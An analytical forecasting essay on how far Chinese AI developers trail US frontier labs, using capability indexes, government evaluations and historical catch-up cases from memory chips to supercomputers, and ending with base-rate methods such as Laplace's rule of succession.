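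K3 can fairly be described as "a matter of weeks" behind in programming, but not in general capability. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of about seven months at the low end and three months at the high end on its trend line for frontier models. Even three months is about twice the lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Why Stanford and Epoch AI disagree about who has led

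Stanford HAI and Epoch AI disagree about whether a Chinese model has ever led because they measure different things and treat near-ties differently.

In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by five Arena points. By the formula above, users would prefer o1 in 50.7 percent of comparisons, which is practically a tie, and small changes in the votes can reverse their order. On the ECI, the two models were three points apart, or about two and a half months of progress at the current pace.

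There are also many more rankings than general indexes. Counting a win on any well-known leaderboard, such as K3's in front-end coding, gives several Chinese leads, while the ECI shows none in almost four years. So for the question recommended earlier, no Chinese company has led yet.

### Benchmark selection and a US agency as judge

The estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind the frontier depends heavily on three of the nine benchmarks CAISI used. On the six public tests of science, mathematics and routine programming, V4 Pro was at most seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5. It was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three: a hacking test, a set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, in which models rewrite software in another programming language. The puzzles and PortBench are not public.

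Followers may look further behind on private tests because companies can train models to do well on public ones, which would make the private tests more trustworthy. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate more on the public ones. For example, Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8. Another possible explanation is that an American agency chose tests on which American models do well, and outsiders cannot check the private ones.

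CAISI has an interest in the result. NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, calls CAISI a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The measured lag also depends on the choice of subjects. Cybersecurity, where Chinese models are weakest, counts for a fifth of the overall score in the DeepSeek evaluation, and giving it less weight would shorten the lag.

Still, there are good reasons to accept CAISI's figures as roughly right. It fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the models with the settings their developers recommend and reproduced some of the developers' own scores. For GLM-5.2 it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. The best check is the ECI, which Epoch AI, a private research group, calculates from a different collection of tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores 149.2 points on it, just below GPT-5's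 150, so both methods match V4 Pro with GPT-5.

The rule for deciding when a follower has caught up can matter as much as the tests. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model plausibly equalled an earlier leader, given the uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag in the same data was six months.

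### Models that companies keep back

Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model and offered it to selected organisations. scaling01 estimates its ECI at about 161, well above K3's. Counting this model hardly changes K3's backward-looking gap, because OpenAI's public GPT-5.4 Pro had passed K3's level by 5 March. Dating the American lead from 24 February instead would raise the lower end of K3's range from 4.4 months to 4.7.

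Unreleased models have a larger effect on the forward-looking gap, because followers will have to match models stronger than those already released. scaling01 projects that Chinese models would need about 11 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview to match it. In July the analyst also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished training still stronger models and were holding them back. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the effect on the gap depends on the difference in how long each side waits to release them. More thorough safety testing in America could add about a month to the true lag, according to scaling01.

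Comparisons of public models understate the gap most in cybersecurity, where companies have the strongest reason to restrict access. In CAISI's July evaluation, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, against 41 percent for the best public model in the comparison and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. Comparing only public models would have missed almost half of the 36-point gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2.

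Safeguards can also lower a public model's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 handled about 8 percent of the tasks. Independent testers could not examine the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Lags between public models therefore probably understate the gap between the companies' internal models, and an American company that loses first place may have a stronger model ready to release.

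### Readings from the autumn of 2026

The news in September and early October favoured China. After DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, Bloomberg Intelligence reported its record low of 3 percent, and Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months (China Daily). American companies then released new models, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on the Artificial Analysis index (2026). After Z.ai released GLM-5.4, the best Chinese model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 12th place.

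Twelfth place makes the gap look larger than it is, because each of the three American leaders has several versions of its models on the list. A follower can drop many places by falling slightly behind a few companies. Converting a rank into months of lag requires the scores and their history.

If the frontier has kept rising at the pace of Epoch AI's trend line, it should be at about 169 in early December 2026. A model five months behind would score about 163, slightly above Claude Fable 5. A Chinese model at 160 would be seven to eight months behind, even though it would beat K3 by almost three points.

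A reasonable estimate of the followers' lag on public models in December is five months, with a plausible range of three to eight. The five-month figure is based on K3's ECI score and CAISI's estimate of a six-month lag for GLM-5.2. The lower end of the range allows for the progress Moonshot and DeepSeek made in the autumn, and the upper end allows for the American releases that followed.

### What a lag of five months means in capability

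METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. It expresses this length as the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. A lag of *m* months therefore corresponds to a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in task length:

| Lag in months | How many times longer the leader's tasks are |
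|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 4.7 |

If the follower is five months behind and the leader's model can complete a task that takes a person 20 hours, the follower's model can complete one that takes about 7.6 hours. This estimate is rough because the follower may be closer in some skills than in others. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling in task length. By that rule, K3's 5.2-point gap with Claude Fable 5 means a difference in task length of about a factor of 2.

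If both sides' task lengths keep doubling at the same pace, the lag stays at five months and the factor at 2.6, but the difference in hours keeps growing. After two more doublings, the leader's model could complete 80-hour tasks and the follower's 31-hour tasks, and the difference would have grown from about 12 hours to about 49.

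## How leadership changed hands in earlier technologies

A forecaster cannot tell from a five-month lag whether the follower will ever take the lead. Samsung was about three years behind in memory chips in 1984 and led the world eight years later. Chinese engineers have worked on jet engines for decades, but China's newest airliner still flies with Western ones.

Histories of earlier technology industries usually define the leader by market share. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, does so because technical leadership is hard to establish. In the 2000s, for example, Japan's Toshiba developed new generations of flash memory faster, but Samsung mass-produced them sooner and sold more. Toshiba might have counted as the leader if the measure had been the most capable product, as it is for AI.

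### Memory chips

DRAM chips hold the data a computer is working on. American companies led this market in the 1970s, and Japanese companies repeatedly came close to catching up. When the Japanese companies could nearly match the 1K chip, which stores about a thousand bits, the Americans released the 4K chip. By the time the Japanese companies could nearly make that one, the Americans had the 16K.

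Japanese companies then began developing the 64K chip while still catching up on the 16K, and had it ready in 1979, at nearly the same time as the Americans. Their chips were also better and cheaper. When Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers in 1980, the best American company's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese company's. Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, date the change of leader to 1982. Later in the decade Japan's share of DRAM production reached 90 percent, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances*.

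Japan's chipmakers could do this partly because they invested more. From 1973 to 1978 they invested 17.8 percent of their sales in plant and equipment, compared with 12 percent for American producers. Most of the Japanese firms belonged to large electronics groups that could keep paying for new factories during a recession. The government helped with tariffs and a joint research programme, the VLSI Project, but historians disagree about how much the programme achieved. Shin notes that only 15 to 20 percent of the project's budget went to shared laboratories.

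Samsung used the same method against Japan. According to *FAB / VOL. II*, an informal online history, it was about three years behind with its 256K chip in 1984, two years behind in 1986, one year behind in 1988 and level in 1990. Samsung developed the 4M and 16M chips at almost the same time, and in 1987 it chose a risky design that stacked the memory cells upwards, when most of the industry etched them down into the silicon (Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle*). It became the largest DRAM producer in 1992 and the largest producer of all memory chips in 1993.

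An American policy helped Samsung by accident. In 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on minimum prices for DRAM in the American market, to protect American producers from Japanese competition. This let Korean companies undercut the Japanese.

A company can lead years before its country does. Samsung became the largest memory company in 1993, but South Korea did not overtake Japan in memory until 1999. South Korea has mostly stayed ahead since then. In early 2025 another South Korean company, SK Hynix, passed Samsung in DRAM revenue by selling the stacked memory that AI chips need.

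A lead in one product may also not spread to the whole industry. Japan's share of all semiconductor sales peaked at 46 percent in 1988 (Hutcheson, *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry*). By 1993 the United States was back in first place with 43 percent to Japan's 40, largely because of Intel's microprocessors (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*).

### Chip factories and telecom equipment

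Intel also had the world's most advanced chip factories for decades but lost that position in about six years. In 2012 it began selling chips with a new three-dimensional transistor, the FinFET. Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, followed about three years later. Intel planned a new process for 2016 that would fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area. The process had too many defects, and Intel did not ship it in large volumes until 2019. TSMC took smaller steps and started mass production of a comparable process in 2018.

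Intel had helped pay for the machines that widened TSMC's lead. In 2012 it agreed to invest about $4 billion in the Dutch company ASML, partly to speed up extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits using very short-wavelength light. TSMC was using EUV in mass production by 2019, while Intel released its first product made with EUV at the end of 2023. TSMC also had more practice, since it made huge numbers of phone chips for Apple and others. Still, TSMC took 31 years from its founding in 1987 to reach first place.

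Huawei, founded in 1987, took 25 years to become the largest maker of telecom equipment, passing Sweden's Ericsson in revenue in 2012. It began by reselling telephone switches, then built its own and sold them in rural China, where foreign suppliers did little business. Its prices were low, and Chinese state banks lent generously to its foreign customers. Its North American rivals were also in trouble. Lucent merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, and Canada's Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

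Starting in 2019, the United States cut Huawei off from advanced chips. Huawei's phone sales collapsed for several years, but it remained the largest telecom equipment maker, with roughly 30 percent of the world market. This was partly because network equipment can use older chips than phones can. It suggests that a chip embargo does the most damage to products that need the newest chips, as frontier AI does.

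### Solar panels, batteries and electric cars

China's fastest rise was in solar panels. In 2004 it made only a few percent of the world's solar cells, and Japan was the largest producer. By about 2008 China was first, and by 2021 it had more than 80 percent of every main stage of production. The technology hardly changed in these years. Chinese companies bought machines from European suppliers and built large factories with cheap loans. Most of the early demand came from abroad, especially from Germany, which subsidised solar electricity.

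In batteries, China did protect its home market. American and Japanese researchers developed the lithium-ion battery, and Japan's Panasonic was the largest supplier for electric cars until China's CATL, founded in 2011, passed it in 2017. For several years, the Chinese government had tied its electric-car subsidies to a list of approved battery makers that left out the leading South Korean companies. China made 77 percent of the world's electric batteries in 2022, according to a 2024 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

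The lead in electric cars took longer to change hands. The Chinese government decided more than 20 years ago to become a leader in them. In 2007 it appointed Wan Gang, an engineer who had worked for Audi, as science minister. It reportedly spent $29 billion on subsidies and tax breaks between 2009 and 2022. BYD sold more battery-powered cars than Tesla in the last quarter of 2023, fell behind again, and then outsold Tesla over the whole of 2025, by about 2.26 million to 1.64 million. A forecasting question about BYD leading "at any time" would have resolved two years earlier than one about it leading for a full year.

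### Leads that lasted

ASML has led in lithography machines for more than 20 years. Philips and another Dutch company founded it in 1984, when Japan's Nikon and Canon were taking over the market from American companies, and it passed Nikon around 2002. The move to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography could have given a rival an opening, but ASML had worked on EUV since the late 1990s, with help from American national laboratories and money from its customers. Nikon and Canon gave up on EUV, and ASML is now the only company that makes EUV machines.

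Leadership in large aircraft engines has changed even less. General Electric, Pratt & Whitney, Rolls-Royce and General Electric's joint venture with France's Safran have supplied the engines for nearly all large airliners for decades. The blades in these engines work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, and a competitor cannot learn to make them by taking an engine apart. Airlines also want years of safety records before they buy. Janes, a defence publisher, reported in July 2024 that China was still working towards making all the engines for its own front-line military aircraft.

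Microsoft kept its lead in PC operating systems because people bought Windows to run their programs, and developers wrote programs for Windows because people had it. Linux was free and anyone could modify it, but it won only a few percent of PCs. China's government supported a version called Red Flag Linux, whose developer closed in 2014. Windows lost importance only when people moved to phones, and the new leader was also American. Google's Android became the most used system for going online in 2017.

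Google has handled roughly nine in ten web searches worldwide for most of the past two decades. China's Baidu and Russia's Yandex lead at home but have never come close to Google abroad. Tang Jie of Z.ai told the Beijing panel that his company had expected AI chatbots to replace search, but that Google "reinvented itself" (Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*).

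AI companies have less protection of this kind than Microsoft or Google had. A developer can often switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code, and an index of capability doesn't measure customers' habits. ASML and the engine makers are more relevant examples because their leads depend on knowledge and equipment that others can't easily obtain.

### The Soviet bomb and the space race

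The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States and sooner than American analysts had expected. Three weeks later, before everyone had heard about the test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviet government had given the project almost unlimited resources, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had supplied the American design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied.

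Copying works best when the leader's technology is not changing. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly by matching the 1945 bomb, a known design that worked. But the United States stayed ahead, testing a hydrogen bomb in 1952, while the Soviet Union did not test a comparable two-stage design until 1955.

The Soviet Union took the early lead in space. It launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, less than four months before the United States launched its own. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, ten months before the first American did. Soviet engineers had the more powerful rocket because they had designed it to carry heavy nuclear warheads. By the mid-1960s the United States was ahead in bringing spacecraft together in orbit, and it landed people on the Moon in 1969. NASA's budget had risen to more than 4 percent of federal spending, a sum the smaller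 Soviet economy could not match.

A determined state can therefore catch up faster than experts expect, and can even lead a new field for a few years. But the United States, the richer side, won the race to the Moon once it decided to pay for it, and it is already spending heavily on AI.

### Why leaders fall behind

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) suggests that success in one period can lead to failure in the next through high wages. In its model, workers become more productive with practice, so the leading country pulls further ahead while the technology stays the same. Then a new technology appears that has more potential but is at first less productive than the old one, because nobody has any practice with it.

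Companies in the leading country have no reason to switch. Companies in the lagging country will switch if

*A*₂ / *A*₁ > *w*₂ / *w*₁

Here *A*₁ is what a worker in the leading country produces with the old technology, *A*₂ is what a beginner produces with the new one, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are wages in the leading and lagging countries. Suppose the old technology yields 100 units a day and the new one 60, and wages in the lagging country are half as high. Since 0.6 is greater than 0.5, the lagging country can undersell the leader using the new technology. As its workers gain practice, they eventually overtake the leader.

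In the model, leadership changes hands only if the difference in wages is large, the new technology looks unproductive at first to experienced producers, experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one, and the new technology has a lot of room to improve. Electric cars fit the model fairly well, because established carmakers were very good at petrol engines and early electric cars were expensive and had a short range. Memory chips fit it badly, because Japan and South Korea pursued the same technology as the leaders and overtook them by manufacturing it better.

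AI has not fitted the economic model well so far either. OpenAI, the leader at the time, introduced reasoning models itself in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed four months later. Companies build reasoning models by training ordinary language models further, so their earlier experience was still useful. Wages also matter less when chips make up much of the cost. The economic model could still apply if a new approach needed far less computing power and looked unpromising to companies that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

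Lee and Malerba allow for more causes. They describe "windows of opportunity" that open when technology, demand or public policy changes, and argue that the result depends on how both the leader and the followers respond. Regional jets are an example of a window that had little to do with invention. Contracts with American pilots' unions kept regional airlines from flying aircraft with more than 50 seats, which favored Canada's Bombardier. When airlines and unions relaxed the limit in the 2000s, demand moved to larger jets, and Brazil's Embraer took the lead in 2005.

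Leaders sometimes stay ahead when the technology changes. Japanese camera makers passed the Germans in the 1960s by adopting the single-lens reflex camera, which German companies had invented but were slow to use. When cameras became digital, the Japanese kept their lead because most of the new camera was like the old one and they already knew how to make the electronics. In a computer simulation by Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017), whether leaders stay ahead also depends on how disruptive the new technology is and how firmly they are tied to the old one.

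This theory explains past changes of leadership better than it predicts future ones. All six industries that Lee and Malerba examine had at least one change of leader, and a window of opportunity is much easier to recognise after someone has used it.

David Mowery and Richard Nelson's *Sources of Industrial Leadership* (1999) compares seven industries and finds that leadership depends on national conditions, such as universities, customers and finance, as well as on the companies themselves. In computers, IBM led in mainframes, Digital Equipment in minicomputers, and Microsoft and Intel in PCs. This history matters for a forecast about nationality because the leading company changed with each new kind of computer but was always American, since the United States had the investors, researchers and early customers that new companies needed.

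In *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (2007), which uses data on Japanese manufacturing, John Sutton argues that a leader may stay in front for years without any special advantage, simply because it started far ahead. Judging whether a lead has lasted unusually long therefore requires knowing how long it would last if market shares moved at random.

The size of a lead means little until one compares it with how much positions usually move. For example, if the difference between two companies' market shares changes at random, typically by 3 percentage points a year, the typical change over four years is 3 × √4, or 6 points. A follower that starts 10 points behind then has about a 5 percent chance of being in front after four years, compared with 31 percent for one that starts 3 points behind.

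Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a country's economic power depends less on being first with a technology than on spreading it through the whole economy. Germany led in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States gained more because it trained many mechanical engineers and used new machines in many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, while American businesses used computers more widely. Having the best AI model is different from having economic power, but the two are connected because companies that use AI widely will help pay for the next model.

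### Research papers and the ASPI tracker

ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker is a popular source for the claim that China already leads in most technologies. The latest edition, presented in March 2026, ranks China first in 69 of 74 technologies (The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, 2026). From 2003 to 2007, China led in three of 64 (Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*). China also moved ahead of the United States in the new edition in natural language processing, the field that includes language models.

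For each technology, the tracker counts the most cited 10 percent of papers from the past five years by the countries where their authors worked. It also rates the risk that one country will gain a monopoly. The risk is high if the leading country publishes more than three times as much of this research as the next one and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. China is now the leading country in 41 technologies with a high risk rating, including machine learning.

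Research papers are a poor guide to which country leads in products. Zhang (2023) argues in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality* that ASPI's tracker does not accurately measure research quality, and that large organisations gain an advantage when their researchers cite one another. ASPI states that the tracker measures research effort, which points to a country's future technological level, not its current one.

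A country or company's research rank can differ greatly from its market position. ASPI explained in 2024 that China publishes more than 70 percent of the most cited research on aircraft engines and has all ten of the top institutions, partly because it is behind and trying to catch up. Taiwan made about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips but ranked seventh in chip research. Huawei, the largest maker of telecom equipment, ranked 58th among institutions in advanced radio communication research. In batteries, however, a research lead came before a market lead.

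AI companies have a strong reason to keep their best methods secret, so counting papers is an especially misleading way to judge who leads in AI. China can lead in published language research while the best language models are American. The tracker is better evidence that China trains many capable researchers, which should help its companies more over ten years than over three.

### What passing the leader required

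The followers that took the lead had some of the same advantages, but no single recipe worked every time.

| Change of leader | New technical generation | Production at scale | Protected home demand | Leader's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips, US to Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Memory chips, Japan to South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Advanced chip factories, Intel to TSMC | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
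| Telecom equipment, to Huawei | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Solar panels, to China | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Batteries, to China | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Electric cars, to China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Production at scale helped in every case, but its value in AI is less certain. Chipmakers learn to reduce defects as they make more wafers. An AI company gets revenue and useful data from its customers, but serving them uses chips that could have trained the next model. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Qwen who gave the estimate of below 20 percent, told the Beijing panel that serving customers already took up most of his team's computing power.

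Chinese AI companies have a protected home market, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. But Yao Shunyu and Yang Qiang, a computer scientist on the same panel, both said that Chinese businesses are less willing to pay for AI than American ones, which limits the market's value.

A mistake by the leader is also less likely to put a foreign company ahead in AI than it was in chipmaking. When Intel's new manufacturing process failed, a Taiwanese company was ready to take its place. If Anthropic made a similar mistake today, OpenAI or Google would probably take first place. A Chinese company would need to pass all three, which becomes much more likely if something holds them all back at once, such as a shortage of electricity or a new American law.

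Frontier AI most resembles memory chips in the late 1970s. New generations arrive quickly, each costs more than the last, and followers keep reaching each generation just after the leader has moved to the next. Japanese chipmakers broke this pattern by working on two generations at once and investing a larger share of their sales than American chipmakers did. Chinese AI companies can try working on two generations at once, but American companies currently have far more money and computing power. AI also resembles advanced chip manufacturing, where a few companies depend on equipment that one or two suppliers control. Unlike TSMC, Chinese companies can't freely buy the best equipment.

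Some features of AI make catching up easier than these comparisons suggest. Samsung started three years behind, while the best Chinese AI companies are only about five months behind. Many AI methods become public within months, and anyone can study an open-weight model, but much of the knowledge in an engine factory stays inside it.

### The comparison with electric cars

In the panel's discussion, Yao took the optimistic view. He argued that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams copy it quickly and can do better in some areas, as they did with electric cars and manufacturing (Geopolitechs). Tesla showed that people would buy electric cars, and Chinese companies then made them more cheaply and in larger numbers. China has some of the same advantages in AI: many engineers, plenty of electricity, dozens of competing companies and a government that treats AI as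 a priority.

Yao also listed what was missing: enough computing power, advanced chipmaking machines, paying business customers, and more people willing to risk working on new approaches. Lin illustrated the last point with electric cars. He recalled that American billionaires invested in early models even though the cars leaked and had safety problems, while Chinese investors have usually preferred safer projects.

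AI also advances faster than battery technology. A good battery from three years ago is still useful, so a follower has time to improve it and cut its cost, whereas a three-year-old AI model is far behind the frontier. Copying a proven approach works much better when the leader keeps that approach for a decade than when it releases a better model every few months.

Established carmakers had a reason to move slowly on electric cars, which competed with the petrol cars that earned their profits. The leading American AI companies have no such reason to hold back. Also, no foreign government stopped China from obtaining the main ingredients of a battery, and China came to process most of the world's lithium itself. The best AI chips, by contrast, rely on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

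The most important difference is that BYD passed Tesla in the number of cars sold, without making the best car on every measure, while leading frontier AI means having the most capable model. The equivalent of BYD's success would be supplying the most widely used models at the lowest prices. The record of electric cars is good evidence that Chinese companies could do that, but weaker evidence that one of them will have the most capable model in the world by 2029 or 2031.

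## Calculating a starting probability

A forecaster can get a starting probability from AI's own history, from the history of a similar field, or from the size of the present gap and how much it tends to change. The three methods give quite different numbers because each depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm or rule out.

### AI's own record and the rule of succession

No company outside the United States has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since its record began in 2023, almost four years ago. Treating that frequency, zero in four, as the probability would imply that a non-US company can never lead, which four years of data can't show. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed a way around this problem in the 18th century, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

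Laplace's rule of succession assumes that the event has the same unknown chance every year, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before the record began. After *n* years without the event, the chance that the next year also passes without it is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After four years without a foreign lead, this gives 5/6. If the fifth year also passes without one, the chance for the sixth is 6/7, and then 7/8 for the seventh. The chance that all three years pass without a foreign lead is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8, or 5/8, because the numbers in the middle cancel. For *m* years the chance of no event is

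(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance that a non-US company leads in at least one year is therefore 37.5 percent over the next three years (1 − 5/8), 44 percent over four (1 − 5/9) and 50 percent over five (1 − 5/10).

A forecaster could also start the count in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom in AI. China has not led in the 14 years since, so the chance that it takes the lead within the next four is 1 − 15/19, or 21 percent. This count is less reliable than the shorter one because no index of general capability covers the early years. It also works only for China, since AlexNet's creators were at the University of Toronto.

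These numbers vary so much because four years is a short record, and the answer depends mostly on the assumption made before it began. In early 2023, the rule would have given a 50 percent chance of a foreign lead in the first year and 80 percent in the first four. Few people who knew the industry would have agreed. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives them a 50 percent chance in the first period.

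In 2021 Tom Davidson, then studying when human-level AI might arrive, proposed a remedy in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson's method lets the forecaster choose the chance for the first year, along with the start date and how strongly to hold the initial belief. In a simple version, a first-year chance of 1 in *k* changes the formula for no event to

(*n* + *k* − 1) / (*n* + *m* + *k* − 1)

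The table applies it to the same four years without a foreign lead.

| Assumed chance in the first year | Lead within 3 years | Within 4 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 37.5 percent | 44 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 in 5 | 27 percent | 33 percent | 38 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 19 percent | 24 percent | 28 percent |
| 1 in 20 | 12 percent | 15 percent | 18 percent |

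Starting Laplace's count in 2012 has the same effect as starting in 2023 with a first-year chance of 1 in 12. Either way, before seeing any data, the forecaster has to judge how likely a foreign lead is.

The unit of time also matters, though less. Four years without a foreign lead give a 44 percent chance of one in the next four years if the forecaster counts in years, and 49 percent if the forecaster counts in months. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) suggests a correction that removes this difference. For an event that has never happened, the corrected probability is *m*/(*n* + *m*), which gives 50 percent for the next four years.

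Counting models instead of years seems to provide more data. In Epoch AI's September figures, 18 models in a row set a new overall record, and American companies made all of them. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 20 chance that the next record-setter will be foreign. But models have set new records about five times a year, so the chance of at least one foreign record in four years is a little over half. The 18 records are also not independent, because the same three companies set them with much the same staff and equipment.

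All these figures are chances of leading at some time. The chance of leading on the final day also depends on how long foreign leads last. If they last a year on average, the formula for takeovers and spells in the section on wording converts a 44 percent chance of leading at some time into about a 13 percent chance of leading on the final day, and 21 percent into about 5 percent. If they last three years, the results are 26 and 12 percent. AI's record contains no foreign leads, so we can't use it to choose between these durations.

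### What happened in supercomputing

Supercomputers have a much longer record. Every June and November since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest machines by how quickly they solve a large set of equations. Over 68 lists, the fastest machine was in the United States 38 times, in Japan 17 times and in China 13 times.

We take every list with an American machine in first place and look up which country was first three, four and five years later. For example, the American machine Roadrunner led in June 2009 and China's Tianhe-2 led in June 2013, so the June 2009 list counts as a Chinese lead after four years. There are fewer lists to count for longer periods because the most recent ones don't have a result yet.

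| Years later | American-led lists with a result | Non-US machine first | Chinese machine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 16 (47 percent) | 6 (18 percent) |
| 4 | 32 | 15 (47 percent) | 8 (25 percent) |
| 5 | 30 | 15 (50 percent) | 8 (27 percent) |

This count directly estimates the chance of leading on a fixed date. Leading at any point during the period is much easier. In 26 of the 32 cases, or 81 percent, a foreign machine was first on at least one list in the next four years.

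The table is less precise than it looks because the United States lost first place only seven times, and each loss affects several rows of overlapping data. Japan's Earth Simulator, which led from 2002 to 2004, accounts for five of the 15 foreign leads after four years. At the end of 2025, before a new Chinese machine took first place, the four-year figure would have been 13 in 30, or 43 percent.

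The United States has led AI for four years without interruption, but it could still be as likely to lose that lead as it was in supercomputing. There, it lost first place after seven of the 38 lists it led and kept it after the other 31. The chance of keeping it eight times in a row, which takes four years, is (31/38)⁸, or 20 percent. If the United States lost the AI lead at the same rate, its unbroken record since 2023 would be only mildly surprising.

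#### China's missing machines

The list depends on owners submitting their machines, and for several years China held back its best ones. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates this to about 2021, after the United States placed trade restrictions on Chinese supercomputing organisations. In the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, a Chinese scientist attributed it to worsening relations with the United States. The number of Chinese machines on the list fell from 134 in June 2023 to 18 in November 2026.

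The official history may therefore name the wrong leader. Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* reports that China secretly set up a machine in 2021 that could sustain about 1.05 exaflops, or 1.05 quintillion calculations a second. A second machine, Tianhe-3, reached about 1.3 exaflops. *Fastest supercomputer by year* lists the American machine Frontier as taking first place in June 2022 with 1.10 exaflops. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, said in *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* that the missing machines alter the historical record.

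If Tianhe-3 was running by June 2022, China probably led until the American machine El Capitan appeared in November 2024. Changing the lists for that period raises the four-year figure from 47 percent (15 in 32) to 57 percent (17 in 30), and the Chinese figure from 25 to 33 percent. The correction is uncertain, but the figures from the official lists are probably too low.

China returned to the top of the TOP500 supercomputer ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that uses Chinese processors, and kept first place in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

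#### How far the comparison holds

Supercomputing resembles AI in that a few countries compete, progress is fast and expensive, and an agreed public measure shows who is first. The lead has also gone back and forth between countries, whereas in most of the industries in the previous section, a country that lost the lead rarely regained it within a few years.

The most important difference is that a government can more or less buy first place in supercomputing. The Earth Simulator was almost five times as fast as the machine it replaced in first place. A developer of AI models can also spend heavily, but it has to find better training methods, and its rivals release new models every few months. Another difference is that China could once buy foreign parts freely. Tianhe-2 led for three years with American processors from Intel.

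First place on the list has also become a poor guide to computing power for AI. LineShine came fourth on a test that uses less precise arithmetic, as AI training does. It reached 7.92 exaflops, compared with El Capitan's 16.7, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Microsoft, Amazon and Google mostly don't submit the huge machines they have built for AI. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine would not be in the top five if they did (The Standard's *China beats US with world’s fastest supercomputer* (2026)).

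It is also hard to say whether the Chinese or the wider foreign figure is the better guide. The foreign figure of 47 percent is probably too high, because Japan supplied seven of the 15 foreign leads after four years, and Japanese companies are much further from the frontier in AI. But the early lists pull down the Chinese figure of 25 percent, because China wasn't a serious competitor in supercomputing until about 2010.

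### Selection bias

One objection to the supercomputer list is that whoever chose it knew first place had changed hands many times. A similar count of aircraft engines or PC operating systems would have found no Chinese lead.

Selection bias arises when the way people collect cases makes one outcome more common among those cases than in the world. Books and articles about industrial leadership mostly describe companies that overtook someone, because a leader that stays ahead for 30 years is less interesting to write about. A forecaster working from memory will list Samsung, Huawei and BYD. Companies that tried to overtake a leader and failed are much harder to remember, and many of them no longer exist.

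Counting industries instead of years makes the error worse, because an industry can change leaders twice and still be likely to keep the same one for the next four years. Leadership in memory chips passed from the United States to Japan in 1982 and from Japan to South Korea in 1992. Across all possible starting dates in the 52 years from 1970 to 2022, a change came within the next four years for only eight years' worth, or 15 percent. Counted as a single industry, memory chips would look like strong evidence that leaders fall.

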